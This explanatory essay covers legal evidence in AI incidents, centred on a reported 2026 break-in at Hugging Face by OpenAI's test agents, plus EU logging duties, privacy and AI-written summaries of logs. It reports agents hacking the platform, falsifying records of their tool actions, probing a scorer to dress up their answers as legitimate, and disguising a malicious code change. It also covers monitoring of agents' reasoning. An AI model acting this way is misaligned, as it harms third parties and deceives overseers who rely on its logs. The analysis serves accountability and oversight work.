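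If an agent's written reasoning doesn't mention an instruction, that is only weak evidence that the instruction had no influence. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a planted instruction did or did not influence an agent, and such agents mention real influences a quarter of the time. If the reasoning doesn't mention the instruction, the chance that it influenced the agent falls only from 50 to about 43 per cent.

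An incriminating passage is much more informative, particularly when the task was hard. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models had trouble hiding their intentions from a monitor when they could not do the task without written reasoning. These studies used older models, and the results could differ for current ones. Still, a court should give reasoning recorded during the event far more weight than an explanation requested afterwards, and should look for actions that confirm the recorded reasoning.

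### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face provided the first detailed evidence. *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which state attorneys general sent on 4 August, relied on Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 "attacker actions". The states also demanded that OpenAI immediately preserve all potentially relevant documents and data, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Such a letter is not a court order, but a company that receives one will find it hard to claim later that it did not foresee a lawsuit.

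OpenAI investigated the agents' activity itself and hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also let three researchers investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

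The researchers checked the two sets against each other by picking 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts wrote well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had small gaps, and the researchers estimated that they had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. They also had no times for individual actions, so they estimated these and tested the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Comparing the two sets would not reveal an event missing from both, and both came from OpenAI.

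In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, agents had falsified the record of a tool action, so that the transcript showed one command when another had run. The researchers found only small, obvious tests but could not rule out subtler cases. A hash would not have revealed the problem, because these records were already false when the system saved them. *The agents used better integrity primitives*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the falsified records disprove OpenAI's statement that attempts at manipulation had not affected the logs that graders and monitors saw. The records are hard to reconcile with that statement, unless the graders and monitors used different logs from those OpenAI gave the researchers.

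The states' letter said the agents meant to steal an answer key to cheat on their test, and Hugging Face had reached a similar conclusion. After reading the agents' reasoning in the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Their conclusion rests partly on what the agents wrote about themselves, but it also fits what the agents did. The agents had already worked out the answers to their tasks, yet they kept looking for ways to make those answers seem legitimately obtained.

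The researchers could not rerun the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Because the model was encrypted, it may still exist, and a court could perhaps order supervised tests. The researchers had also agreed to a limited scope and could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, or what the agents did after 13 July.

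Some readers of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, objected to calling the investigation independent, because OpenAI could redact the text and decide whether to invite the researchers back. Such control was not unusual, as METR (2026) also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publishing its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved in the attack. The criticism is a good reason to doubt that the researchers saw everything, but a weaker reason to doubt what they reported, much of which was embarrassing to OpenAI. The researchers also stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

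### What California received

California could compel answers, but it seems to have received fewer detailed records than the invited researchers. The state served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued on 16 November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. This is the state's account, and a company expecting a lawsuit has reason to disclose less to a prosecutor than to researchers whose report it can edit.

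The state makes the complaint's factual claims "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but does not claim to know them first-hand. The Florida Attorney General did much the same in a June 2026 complaint against OpenAI, claiming personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. Complaints are not evidence, so both states will have to prove their claims with records or witnesses.

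Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Courts generally let a party use an opponent's own statements against it, so California can probably prove the first number without obtaining any logs. The difference could prove concealment only if the state also showed that both counts used the same definition of an incident.

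Private plaintiffs start with even less evidence, since they usually can't demand documents before they sue. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups sued five AI companies. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports for incidents such as a false tip that an AI model sent to Philadelphia police. News reports are enough to begin a case, but they are usually hearsay at trial.

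*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. A company's log of what it noticed, and when, may therefore itself be AI output, and someone has to establish its reliability. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones or at least review the work.

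### Duties to keep logs under the EU AI Act

The European Union has written such duties into law, but most do not apply yet. The Act's main logging rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to rank job applicants. A 2026 amendment postponed these rules by more than a year.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system to record events automatically (Article 12) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts |
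| Keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Providers and professional users of high-risk systems | The same dates |
| Report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for a death or major disruption (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | In practice, when the high-risk rules begin |
| Record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" (Article 55) | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

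A six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a lawsuit. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, generally gives an injured person three years to sue. A company may have lawfully deleted the logs before the person sues, unless someone asked it to keep them. Article 12 of the AI Act also leaves open much of what the logs must contain. It requires systems to log events that help to identify risks, but it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those contents include the database searched and the input that produced a match.

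Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Quickly repairing a faulty model may protect the public, but it also destroys the version that investigators need to test. The provider could usually avoid this by keeping a sealed copy of the faulty version.

Article 55 contains the duty most relevant to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, but it may not fully cover them. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI says the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype it never intended to release. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents. A report would also be required only if the harm was serious enough.

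### Privacy, trade secrets and access

Keeping chat logs longer helps investigators but puts users' privacy at greater risk, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and legal troubles. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled users about outside companies reading their conversations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests redacting logs in ordinary incident reports, giving investigators fuller logs when a case merits them, and storing logs longer where agents do riskier work. This is more sensible than keeping every chat indefinitely, though it depends on predicting correctly which work is risky.

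Redaction can also hide the cause of an incident. If an agent deleted a database because of a line in a customer's email, redacting the email from the log makes the deletion look spontaneous. A judge can avoid this by letting the opposing experts read the full log under a protective order, which forbids them to share it.

Companies also have genuine trade secrets in their models and training methods. For example, OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues print only 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. Secrecy is harder to justify when someone's liberty is at stake. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a murder defendant's experts access to the source code of a DNA-analysis program, even though the program's maker objected that the code was secret.

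People could be prosecuted for what their AI agents did without having access to records that might help their defense. Suppose police charge a man with hacking because his AI agent broke into a company's network while looking for cheap flights. He can probably export his own instructions, which may show that he asked only for flights. But he can't see the developer's hidden instructions, any warnings from its monitors, or reports that the same model had done this for other users. The prosecution may not have these records either, in which case its duty to share evidence won't help him. He would need to subpoena the developer, which has a strong interest in blaming him.

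In civil cases, the EU's new product liability directive lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective until the company proves otherwise. This gives companies a reason to keep good logs, because they may need them to rebut the presumption. The directive doesn't help defendants in criminal cases, such as someone charged with hacking.

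### An AI-written summary of the logs

Even with full access, nobody could read the Hugging Face transcripts unaided in a reasonable time, because many ran to millions of tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Lawyers will want to use a model in the same way and show the jury its summary.

Federal Rule 1006 already allows a party to offer a summary to prove the contents of records too long to examine conveniently in court, if the other side can examine or copy the originals. Judges normally expect the summary to be accurate and a witness to explain how it was made. A program's count of the log lines that contain a certain command fits this rule easily, because anyone can run the count again. A statement such as "the agents knew they were breaking the rules" interprets the records, so it falls outside the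 rule and should have to pass the test for expert opinion. If no expert adopted the statement, it could escape that test, which is the gap draft Rule 707 was meant to close.

OpenAI's experience suggests that such a summary would have trouble passing that test without close human checking. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When an agent in the incident disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one, the summary did not make the deception clear. Wijk and colleagues thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most such errors. They also could not rule out that the program had misled them deliberately, since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. An expert could reduce that risk by using a model from another company.

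An expert could also check the summary against a random sample, but a small sample leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose that, according to the summary, none of 1,300 transcripts shows a certain act, and the expert reads 100 and finds none. As many as 36 could still show it, because a sample of that size would miss all 36 about one time in twenty. A claim that something *did* happen is much easier to verify, because the expert can use the summary as an index, read the passages the program found, and put those original log lines before the jury as the evidence.

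The other side needs to be able to search the logs for passages that the program missed. In six days, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. An injured person who receives the same logs on a hard drive has the access that Rule 1006 requires, but may not be able to afford to search them.
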